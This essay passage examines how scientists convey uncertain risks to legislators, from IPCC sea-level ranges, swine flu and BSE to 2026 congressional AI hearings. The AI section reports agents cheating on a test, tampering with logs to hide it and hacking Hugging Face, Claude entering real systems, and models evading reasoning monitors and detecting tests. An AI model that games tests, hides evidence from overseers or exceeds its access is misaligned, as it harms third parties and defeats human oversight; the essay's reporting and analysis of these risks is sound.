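The IPCC had the opposite problem with sea level. Its 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s across all its emissions scenarios. The report stated in the heading above those figures that they excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

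Ice sheets lose ice partly by melting and partly by sliding into the sea. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up, but the models of the time could not reproduce this, and the panel found too little published work for an estimate. It assumed that ice would keep flowing at its 1993–2003 rate. The panel noted that faster flow might add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper figures for sea-level rise. It said it could not rule out more and knew too little to give an upper bound.

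All of this was honest, but the range was easier to remember than the heading. The IPCC's 2001 report had given 9 to 88 centimetres, so a reader who compared the top figures could conclude that the danger had shrunk. A *Wall Street Journal* editorial in February 2007 presented the new estimates as a large cut. By November the IPCC was warning readers, in its summary of the 2007 volumes, not to treat the upper values as upper bounds.

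Michael Oppenheimer, who had testified beside Hansen in 1988, argued in *Science* that year with three colleagues that the search for consensus was part of the problem. Authors give numbers for the processes they understand and can agree on, and those numbers anchor policymakers' expectations. The processes that experts disagree about, which may be the most dangerous, are described in the surrounding text.

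The IPCC's 2021 report handled much the same ignorance differently. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 centimetres to 1.01 metres by 2100. A dashed line on the same graph showed a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" approaching 2 metres. A storyline describes how an outcome could come about without giving its probability. In this one, floating ice shelves break up early, the ice cliffs behind them collapse, and Greenland melts faster than expected. The report expressed low confidence in the higher figure but could not rule it out because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets.

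This is a clear improvement, because someone who looks only at the graph now sees the danger. But "low-likelihood" is itself a judgement of likelihood, and the authors could not say how low, which a city planning a sea wall would want to know. A storyline would at least let a panel that can't defend a percentage describe how people might lose control of an AI system, instead of saying nothing.

### Do scientists understate?

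In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Oppenheimer argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* that the sea-level case was part of a pattern. They reviewed studies and found that IPCC assessments had underpredicted important features of climate change more often than they had overpredicted them. They suggested that scientists value restraint and moderation so highly that they hold dramatic results to a higher standard of proof than less dramatic ones.

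Hansen gives a blunter explanation. Peer reviewers and grant funders quickly punish a scientist who raises a false alarm, but nobody punishes a scientist for "fiddling while Rome burns".

Both explanations are plausible, but the record of temperature projections does not fit a general bias toward understatement. Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic error in either direction across the models they tested, and the IPCC's own 1990 projection ran too warm because it assumed forcings would grow 55% faster than they did. Understatement seems most likely when a process is poorly understood and a panel leaves it out until someone can model it. AI takeover is also poorly understood, so a cautious AI panel could understate the risk in the same way. That is a reason to look for omitted risks, but not to add a few points to every estimate.

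The IPCC's most embarrassing error was an overstatement. Its 2007 volume on impacts described the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high". The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010. The United Nations and the panel's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures.

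The council's committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that August. It judged the IPCC's process successful overall but wanted the IPCC to correct errors faster, adopt a policy on conflicts of interest and have editors make sure that authors answered reviewers. It also found that the impacts volume had given "high confidence" to statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to disprove. It recommended that authors state a probability only when they have enough evidence, and that they explain the basis for it. The guidance that Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote later that year took up these points.

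### The witness and the panel compared

Hansen's 1988 testimony drew attention and a quick response. Craig reports that members of Congress sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide within weeks. In 1990 the IPCC still thought scientists were unlikely to detect the greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more, and only in 1995 did it find that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence. Hansen was right about the cause, but that does not prove that the evidence in 1988 justified so much confidence. He also forecast that 1988 would be the warmest year on record, which senators could check within months, and it apparently was.

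This gave Hansen a reputation for alarmism, and critics could treat any flaw in his work as a flaw in the case for global warming. The IPCC was harder to dismiss as one man's opinion, and it had procedures for finding and fixing its mistakes. But it was slow, its agreed range did not show what its members feared, and one bad paragraph about glaciers embarrassed hundreds of authors who had never seen it. Despite working by consensus, the panel also made Hansen's main forecasting error, expecting greenhouse gases to grow faster than they did.

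The 1989 hearing briefly gave senators the benefits of both a strong witness and a cautious consensus. Jerry Mahlman, who ran another federal climate laboratory, put the chance of more extensive droughts in the middle of continents at about two in three. Hansen then told Gore that he thought the chance was much higher, partly because of studies not yet published, and that this was his opinion and not the truth. Senators could see how far Hansen's view differed from another expert's, and why.

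## Epidemic disease: worst cases, reassurance and changed advice

In March 1976 a committee of American influenza experts also differed on how likely a disaster was, but the officials who acted on its advice never heard its members' estimates of the odds.

### Swine flu, 1976

That February a new influenza virus killed an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and made about a dozen others ill. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it, but investigators found no spread between people anywhere else.

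David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), consulted his vaccine advisers on 10 March. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the next health secretary requested, reports that most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Nobody gave a figure at the meeting, because they saw such figures as personal judgements and not scientific facts. The danger then sounded greater as the advice moved up through the government.

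| Stage, 1976 | Wording |
|---|---|
| Advisers' meeting, 10 March | A pandemic is possible |
| Sencer's memo, 13 March | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu next season |
| Health secretary David Mathews to the budget director, 15 March | "this virus will kill one million Americans" |
| President Gerald Ford's announcement, 24 March | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic, but no one knows how serious |
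| Theodore Cooper, assistant secretary for health, to Congress | A "strong possibility" and a "good likelihood" |

Sencer's memo gave the death toll from the 1918 pandemic but not the chance that the new virus would be as deadly. Few of the advisers expected it to be. If the chance of a pandemic was 10%, and the chance that a pandemic would be as bad as the one in 1918 was also 10%, the chance of a pandemic that bad was only 1%.

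The memo also treated two decisions as one. Manufacturers needed an order within about two weeks to secure enough eggs for growing the vaccine, but the government could decide later whether to vaccinate anyone. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. CDC staff had already rejected stockpiling, because a vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread flu across the country faster than that. This was a good reason to start vaccinating at the first sign of another outbreak, but it was a weaker reason to start without one.

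Stating the odds might not have changed the first decision. When Mathews heard that the probability was "unknown", he took it to be above zero. He thought no politician could later tell voters that the government had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%. But with a figure such as 10%, everyone would have remembered that there would most likely be no pandemic, and that they needed a plan for that outcome.

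Congress voted $135 million in April, and vaccinations began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections, and nine states suspended the programme. A CDC official explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some were bound to die soon after a flu shot. Officials had expected coincidental deaths but had not warned the public, partly because they feared discouraging vaccination.

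No pandemic came. By 16 December, when Cooper suspended the programme, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors had begun reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues at the CDC later counted 532 people who had developed it after vaccination. Some would have developed it anyway, and the team estimated the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or nearly 400 cases in 40 million people. That risk would have been small compared with the danger of a severe pandemic, but without one it was enough to end the programme.

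The advisers' odds were reasonable, and the failure was in what Ford and Congress were told. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that officials who can't get probabilities from experts ask what evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be, a more general form of Alexander's question. Sencer could have made mass vaccination depend on a second outbreak of a stated size.

### Mad cow disease

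British ministers were too reassuring about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease that vets identified in cattle in 1986. In February 1989, a working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood advised them that the risk to people appeared remote, but warned that the implications would be "extremely serious" if that assessment was wrong. It added that complete reassurance might take a decade or more because such diseases develop slowly.

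The working party reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease in sheep, which had apparently not harmed people in two centuries. This was sensible as long as BSE behaved like scrapie, but nobody knew whether it did.

Officials repeated "remote" and left out the warning. In May 1990, after a pet cat died of a similar disease, the chief medical officer, Donald Acheson, announced that everyone could safely eat British beef, including children and hospital patients. Lord Phillips's inquiry found in 2000 that people had cited Southwood's provisional opinion as if it were a scientific certainty. In a Commons debate on the inquiry, a speaker complained that officials had presented their view without recognising that any other might be valid (Hansard, 2001).

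Phillips accepted that ministers had not lied. They and their officials mostly believed the risk was remote, but "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude" (quoted in The Independent). They feared that each new finding would set off a food scare.

The reassurance also weakened the precautions. From November 1989 the safety of beef depended partly on slaughterhouses removing brains, spinal cords and other risky tissue. Phillips found that many of the people enforcing such measures were less rigorous because they did not believe BSE threatened human life.

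On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain. Phillips concluded that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake and that the public felt betrayed.

"Remote" could describe either one person's chance of dying or the chance that BSE could infect people at all. It turned out to be about right for the first, since 178 deaths among some 57 million people is about one in 320,000. As for the second, BSE did infect people. Southwood's group was mainly judging the second risk, but a shopper would naturally think of the first. An official who repeated the full advice, including the ten-year wait, would have had much less to retract in 1996.

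### Building a reasonable worst case

British emergency planners prepare for a "reasonable worst case", the worst version of a hazard that experts still consider plausible. They choose a severe value for each factor and multiply the values together. For pandemic influenza, they assumed half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die, which gives 750,000 deaths in a population of 60 million.

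The result has no stated probability. Suppose each of the two values has a one-in-twenty chance of being reached. The chance of reaching both is one in 400 if they are independent, but it could be as high as one in twenty if the same kind of virus tends to produce both. A minister deciding whether to close schools needs to know which probability is right, though a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare may not.

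In July 2009, during another swine flu pandemic, the chief medical officer for England, Liam Donaldson, published planning figures. In the worst case, 30% of the population would fall ill and 0.35% of those, about 65,000 people, would die. Newspapers correctly reported that swine flu could kill 65,000, but readers had no equally prominent estimate of what would probably happen, and to most people "planning for 65,000 deaths" sounds like expecting them. In her official review the following year, Dame Deirdre Hine put the number of deaths in Britain at 457.

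A worst-case estimate can also be too low. The government's 2017 National Risk Register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only about 100 from a new infectious disease. Planners had based the second figure on outbreaks that countries had contained.

In February 2020 the label caused a different problem. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the British government in a crisis, adopted a reasonable worst case for Covid-19 in which 80% of people caught the virus and 1% of those died, which meant more than 500,000 deaths. Modellers soon reached almost the same total as their central estimate of deaths if nobody did anything. A minister who heard "worst case" could reasonably have thought this outcome unlikely, when the scientists expected something close to it without strong action. SAGE probably relied on this one set of planning assumptions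 for too long. It needed to show ministers a most likely case alongside the worst one, and say what each assumed about the government's response.

### Projections that depend on the response

Anthony Fauci, the director of the US government's infectious disease institute, testified to a House committee on 11 March 2020. He explained that about 3% of known patients had died, but that counting mild and symptomless infections would probably lower the rate to about 1%, ten times that of seasonal flu. When members pressed him on how far the virus would spread, he said he could not give a realistic number without knowing how the country would respond, and that with complacency the number could reach "many, many millions".

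The comparison with flu made headlines and has proved fairly accurate. A large antibody survey in England later put the death rate among people infected in the first wave at 0.9%. But less than two weeks before the hearing, an editorial Fauci co-wrote had said the rate might be considerably below 1%, and critics later used the difference against him. He could have told the committee that his estimate had risen and explained why.

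Five days after the hearing, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, the best-known projection of the pandemic. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures" or spontaneous changes in behaviour. Most of the British figure comes from simple arithmetic. If 81% of 65 million people caught the virus and 0.9% of them died, there would be about 470,000 deaths. The model's detail on age accounts for much of the rest. In the model, isolating the sick and their households and protecting the elderly would roughly halve deaths, to 250,000 in Great Britain. Only much stronger measures could keep patient numbers within hospital capacity.

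On 25 March, two days after Britain's lockdown began, Ferguson told a Commons committee that deaths might now stay below 20,000. The next day Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, told reporters that the British team had "adjusted" its figure from half a million to 20,000. Ferguson had to explain that he had not changed his assessment of the virus. The half-million figure was for an epidemic with no response, and the 20,000 figure was for one under lockdown.

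Because of the lockdown, the estimate of 510,000 deaths could never be tested directly. The condition for the estimate of 20,000 was met, but that estimate proved too low. Hospital deaths alone passed 20,000 within a month. Many more people had caught the virus before the lockdown than scientists realised. The BBC reported that key advisers admitted to the official inquiry that they had underestimated how fast it was spreading.

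A conditional warning is more likely to survive a successful policy if the speaker puts the condition in the same sentence as the number, and gives a second number for the policy that the government may actually choose. It should also include something that people can check whatever the government does, as the antibody survey checked the 0.9%. Ferguson's team might have said:

"If nobody changes their behaviour, about 510,000 people in Britain will die in this epidemic. If you only isolate the sick and protect the elderly, about 250,000 will. If you do more and far fewer die, that won't show the first figure was wrong. You can check our estimate of the death rate, which is 0.9% of those infected."

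A warning about what an AI model could do without its safeguards has the same structure. Unlike epidemiologists, developers can sometimes check such a warning by removing the safeguards in a closed test.

### What ministers heard from SAGE

Ferguson's team was one of several that gave results to SPI-M-O, SAGE's modelling group, which issued consensus statements. On 16 March the group agreed that isolating cases and households and protecting vulnerable people was very unlikely to keep intensive care within capacity. This was probably more useful to ministers than an estimate of total deaths, because it showed that a policy they were considering would very probably fail. But the group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail. John Edmunds, one of its members, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had not been sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. Advisers who guess what politicians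 will accept can unintentionally keep options from them.

Baroness Hallett, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published its second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, in November 2025. The inquiry's announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), summed up her verdict on the response of Britain's four governments as "too little, too late". Hallett (2025) was kinder about the scientific advice. She found that SAGE gave high-quality advice under great pressure, and that its practice of agreeing a single view worked on balance. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, argued that a prime minister who received several opinions would ask which one to believe, and so end up relying on one person.

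However, SAGE's minutes left out minority views and only occasionally stated a confidence level. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the inquiry that SAGE should have stated its confidence consistently from the start. Whitty and the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, tried to convey the range of opinion in person, but that helped only people in the room or those who saw a record of the briefing. Hallett recommends that future minutes state the group's confidence, flag uncertainties more clearly and explain what causes them. She does not want them to record every dissent, because that would cause delay. That seems a fair compromise, although a sentence on the most serious disagreement would take little time. One of SPI-M-O's chairs estimated that reaching consensus took two days at most.

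Clearer minutes would not have solved everything. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Waiting a week multiplies infections by 2.6 if they double every five days, and by five if they double every three days. Advisers could have given Johnson those two results without explaining doubling times.

The inquiry's best-known number is also conditional. According to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025), delays led to about 23,000 avoidable deaths in the first wave. That is a model's estimate of how many fewer people would have died in England if the lockdown had begun a week earlier. Like the figure of 510,000 deaths, it describes a scenario that didn't happen, so nobody can check it by observation.

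### Changing advice in public

On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said that masks did not protect the general public, but that health workers would be at risk without them. On 8 March Fauci said on television that there was no reason to walk around with a mask. On 3 April the CDC recommended that people wear cloth face coverings in public places where they could not keep their distance.

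Officials had some good reasons to change their minds. Evidence had grown that people without symptoms could spread the virus, so a mask might keep a wearer who felt well from infecting others. Cloth coverings also left medical masks for hospitals. But the earlier advice had mixed a claim about evidence with a worry about supply. Fauci acknowledged in June that the shortage had been a concern. Many people concluded that officials had misled them to save masks for hospitals, and found the new advice harder to believe.

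Adams could have separated the evidence about masks from the request to leave them for hospitals: "We don't yet know how much masks help the public. Hospitals are running short, so please leave medical masks for them. If we find that people without symptoms are spreading this, our advice may change." Some people would still have bought masks, perhaps more than after a flat statement that masks didn't work, and that would have worsened the shortage. But officials who overstate the evidence to prevent this will find it harder to persuade people the next time.

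Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested a similar trade-off in survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, published in 2020 as *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*. They varied how people learned about Covid-19 projections, including whether the message played down uncertainty and whether the projections later proved wrong. Playing down uncertainty could raise support for using the science in policy at first, but news of a reversal could shrink that gain or even reduce trust in science. The experiments recorded immediate reactions to short texts, so they can't show how trust changes over months of revised advice. They do suggest that playing down uncertainty is a poor choice for officials who expect to revise their estimates, even if it is tempting when they need people to act quickly.

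## AI experts before legislators, 2023 to 2026

AI researchers warned the US Senate about catastrophe three years before the autumn 2026 hearings, but they mostly described dangers without giving probabilities.

### Scenarios in 2023

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist testifying beside him, pointed out that senators still hadn't heard Altman's worst fear. Altman then said the industry might cause significant harm to the world in many ways, but he didn't give an example or say how likely such harm was.

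The same subcommittee held another hearing on 25 July, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would supply the missing steps most people would need to carry out a large biological attack. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), the computer scientist asked how people could keep power forever over systems that will eventually be more powerful than they are.

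Russell's question is probably deeper, but senators can now revisit Amodei's scenario because it had a date. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October 2026 statement by Amodei that Anthropic has seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and has blocked possible attempts to misuse them for bioweapons. This roughly fits his forecast, but the evidence comes from his own company, and helping with a weapon is less than supplying every missing step.

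Later that year Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in a statement for a Senate forum. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he set out to show why "we should expect to lose control of the future" to very capable AI systems. "Expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but a senator could not tell whether Bourgon meant 55% or 99%.

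### The September warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two current Anthropic researchers backed him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". Solender (2026) collected these posts three days later in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

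All three used "could", which gives no more idea of the odds than Kent's "possible" did. They also spoke for other people, but none of the posts that Solender quotes gives the share who hold the view, so "the people building AI" might mean most of them or a worried minority.

Coxon's claim changed as others repeated it. Solender's opening sentence moved the deadline from the end of this decade to "the next decade", which could mean 2036. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reported that Coxon had "admitted" the top companies "are aware" that AI could kill everyone. Both phrases present the danger as a fact, so a reader would think the companies knew of it, when Coxon had described what their staff believed.

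Soon afterward, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that a top researcher at the company put the chance above 10%. This gave the public much more information than "could" had, but "more than 10%" is only a lower limit, which 11% and 60% both satisfy. The headline also combined "chance" with "could", so the figure might only be the chance that someone builds a system able to kill everyone, rather than the chance that AI will do so.

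### How Washington responded

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's Republican partner on the kill-switch bill, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said AI needed to flourish. On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

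House leaders showed less urgency. The House had four days of business left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres.

Other politicians thought the warnings were wrong. A senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was mistaken and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. The member agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better, but wanted a new select committee to study it because it would be "a waste" for the member's own staff to do so. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

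Calling the risk a "hoax" also implies that the chance of catastrophe is near zero and that the people who are worried are making it up. Coxon gave up equity to make his warning, which is hard to reconcile with a hoax, although he could be sincere and still be wrong. Trump's own administration had meanwhile asked for safeguards. On 29 September the White House announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to "layers of controls and audits", which Trump described as "morally binding".

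Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), published before the event, lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents that July. In private, senators can ask basic questions without looking foolish, and experts can give frank estimates without worrying about headlines. But nobody outside the room can compare those estimates with the ones the speakers give in public, or quote their answers back to them in two years.

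### The Senate hearing of 30 September

The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), a subcommittee hearing that Hawley chaired, also focused mainly on the attack that Cotra had investigated. In that attack, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. He said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of that larger effort to cheat (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents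 After OpenAI Hack*).

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) wrote that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do. A senator can believe Painter's figures without having any view about extinction, and anyone with the logs can check them. But the figures describe one incident, so they can't show how common such incidents are. Another witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that there had been several "rogue swarms" and that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of them, with six days on its premises. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was worried that companies might never report many such incidents.

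Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, gave the clearest forecast of the day. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to automate AI research, that it was unclear when they would succeed, and that he "personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028". He gave senators a probability and a date, and made clear that the estimate was his own guess. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) contains the full five-minute statement.

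A senator could have learned more by also asking Kokotajlo for his odds by the end of 2027, because a forecast of 50% gets the same Brier score whatever happens. If he thinks each remaining month has the same chance of success, provided it hasn't happened already, his 50% implies about 32% by then (1 − 0.5^(15/27)). If he expects progress to speed up, his answer would be lower. The event also needs a tighter definition, because a company could say that AI does "the whole research process" while people still choose the projects.

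Kokotajlo gave no odds of catastrophe in his spoken statement. He argued that people are getting worse at noticing when an AI system pursues goals of its own, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming harder to follow, and they are getting good enough at hacking to tamper with the evidence. He called putting AI in charge of building AI "a recipe for disaster". The number senators heard was therefore for a step towards catastrophe, and they had to guess how likely that step was to lead to one.

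The sharpest exchange was about the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which developers read for signs of trouble. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret.

"Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said.

Hobbhahn explained that the year before, researchers had found that one OpenAI model's reasoning was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand it. This explanation supports a weaker claim than his answer of "minus 12 months", because it concerns one model whose reasoning people could still partly follow. Kokotajlo told the same senators that reading models' reasoning had given "a decent understanding" for the past few years and that this period "seems to be coming to an end". A senator who remembered only "minus 12 months"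 would think it had already ended. Hobbhahn was more careful about remedies. Asked how anyone could monitor such systems, he said that researchers had no reliable technical solution and that training other models to translate looked "very brittle".

Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos also told senators that AI made attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, but was not necessarily inventing new ones. He described a case in which a simple precaution worked, which few witnesses on AI volunteer. In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

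### What senators did with the testimony

According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Hawley said he was unsure that AI would cause human extinction but was deeply concerned about attacks that had already happened. He and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy planned a bill to make developers liable when their agents hack other systems. "If you break it, you pay for it," Hawley said. The Hugging Face attack was reason enough for the bill, so he didn't need a probability of catastrophe. The bill might make companies more careful in general, but liability can't compensate anyone for extinction, because there would be no survivors. A law written in response to such attacks may therefore do less about the danger that worries Kokotajlo most.

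Hawley was also suspicious of warnings from the companies. He complained that executives say their product is out of control, then deny responsibility for it and ask for an exemption from antitrust law. Lawmakers would probably find a company's warnings about catastrophic risk more credible if it didn't ask for special treatment in the same meeting.

Party views shaped much of the rest of the debate. Democrats on the subcommittee wanted mandatory safety standards, while most of Hawley's fellow Republicans emphasised competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Senator Joni Ernst. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared her worry. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue AI agents loose in its own economy. Ernst and Gallego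 disagreed about what China would do, and a better estimate of the probability of catastrophe would not have settled that.

Altman did not attend. OpenAI said Hawley's invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Those meetings, like Sanders's briefing, produced no public answers that senators could compare.

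### The New York hearing

Five days later the New York City Council held its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner appeared under subpoena. Stan reported that SpaceXAI ignored its subpoena and that the speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court over it.

Coxon's sentence to the council was stronger than his September post. He applied "more likely than not" to humanity losing control of AI, but only "could" to human extinction. If he puts loss of control at 55% and thinks one such case in five would end in extinction, his estimate of the chance of extinction is 11%. If he puts both figures at 90%, it is 81%. Both views fit what he said, so the council could not tell from it how likely he thought extinction was.

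The Associated Press kept Coxon's condition in its summary, writing that without transparency and safeguards "it's more likely that things will spiral out of control". But "more likely" without "than not" only means the risk is higher than it would be with those measures, and a rise from 1% to 2% would fit that description.

Kokotajlo's testimony also lost a qualifier. He had told senators that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack "apparently" had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Gioino's report of the council hearing quotes him on the scores without "apparently". Either Kokotajlo had become more certain in the five days since he spoke to the senators, or the quotation started just after that word.

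| Speaker | Statement | Event | Deadline given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | "About 50% chance" | AI companies automate AI research | End of 2028 |
| Coxon | "More likely than not", on the current path | Humanity loses control of AI | None |
| Turner | "Roughly one in three" | AI takeover | None |
| Anthropic researcher | "More than 10%" | AI kills all humans | None |
| Painter | Counts of agents and messages | An attack that took place | July 2026 |
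| Company staff | No figure | The worst case | None |

One person could believe all the figures in the table without contradiction, because losing control covers more outcomes than a takeover, at least on some definitions, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

The companies' silence on the worst case is harder to defend. Less than a month earlier, a researcher at Anthropic had publicly put the risk above 10%. Anthropic's witness had no duty to present that personal view as the company's, but could have told the council that some of its researchers put the risk that high and, if true, that others put it lower. The four companies had sent policy staff, who may not have known their colleagues' estimates. Instead, they told the council that their systems were already improving people's lives and that the companies were focused on safety. A local report on the hearing was headlined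 *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing* (McDonough, 2026).

### Anthropic's letter about the hacking incidents

Anthropic had run into a different problem with a written statement to Congress. That summer it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its AI model, Claude, had got into the systems of real organisations while trying to break into a made-up target. Anthropic explained that the instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected without Anthropic or its testing partner knowing.

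House members sent the company questions on 10 August in a letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. They noted that the models had run without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its public products. They also raised a separate case, which the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed on 4 August, in which agents running on an Anthropic model had tried to hack real targets.

In a letter to Congress, probably its reply to Casar and his colleagues, Anthropic said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as "evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this position. The quoted wording appears in a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, which Mowshowitz discusses.

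The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why it attacked them. Anthropic had a reasonable defence, since a model that has been told it is offline may take everything it finds for part of the exercise. But Anthropic had not released the logs of those six runs, which could help show whether Claude made that mistake and whether it carried on after seeing signs that the targets were real. The letter also presented the two explanations to senators and representatives as alternatives, though both can be true.

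Casar (2026) also objected to Anthropic's assurance that its normal safeguards "would have prevented the behavior". He wrote that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs, and that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments but said very little about their results. Like the epidemic projections of 2020, the assurance is a claim about what would have happened under different conditions, but Anthropic could test it by rerunning the exercises with the safeguards on. Casar asked for full answers by 15 September.

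The count of incidents also had to be revised. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that the company later found another one. The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is less reassuring than it sounds because six was a minimum. A fairer rate would divide by only the runs in which Claude could reach the internet, which may be far fewer.

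A more careful letter need not have been longer:

"A setup error gave Claude internet access, which is how it reached real systems. We don't yet know whether it recognised that they were real. Here are the logs and the results of our follow-up tests. Our search may have missed other cases."

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed in October that the company could have handled the letter better and took responsibility for it. That was a better response than Hansen's refusal to clarify his remarks on drought. But the correction came after Congress had received the reassurance, and members who read only the first letter may still believe it.

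### Plain warnings and careful ones

Some people who brief politicians think the usual mistake is being too mild. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from Superintelligence* (2025), Leticia García of the campaign group ControlAI described meetings with British parliamentarians, most of whom knew little about the subject. She recommends explaining the danger in plain language and pointing to public warnings by well-known scientists and the heads of AI companies. Nate Soares, Bourgon's colleague, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who are privately alarmed often soften their message for officials, who then conclude that the matter can't be serious. On this view, hedging prevents action because a busy politician who hears "there may be some long-term risks" will move on to something else.

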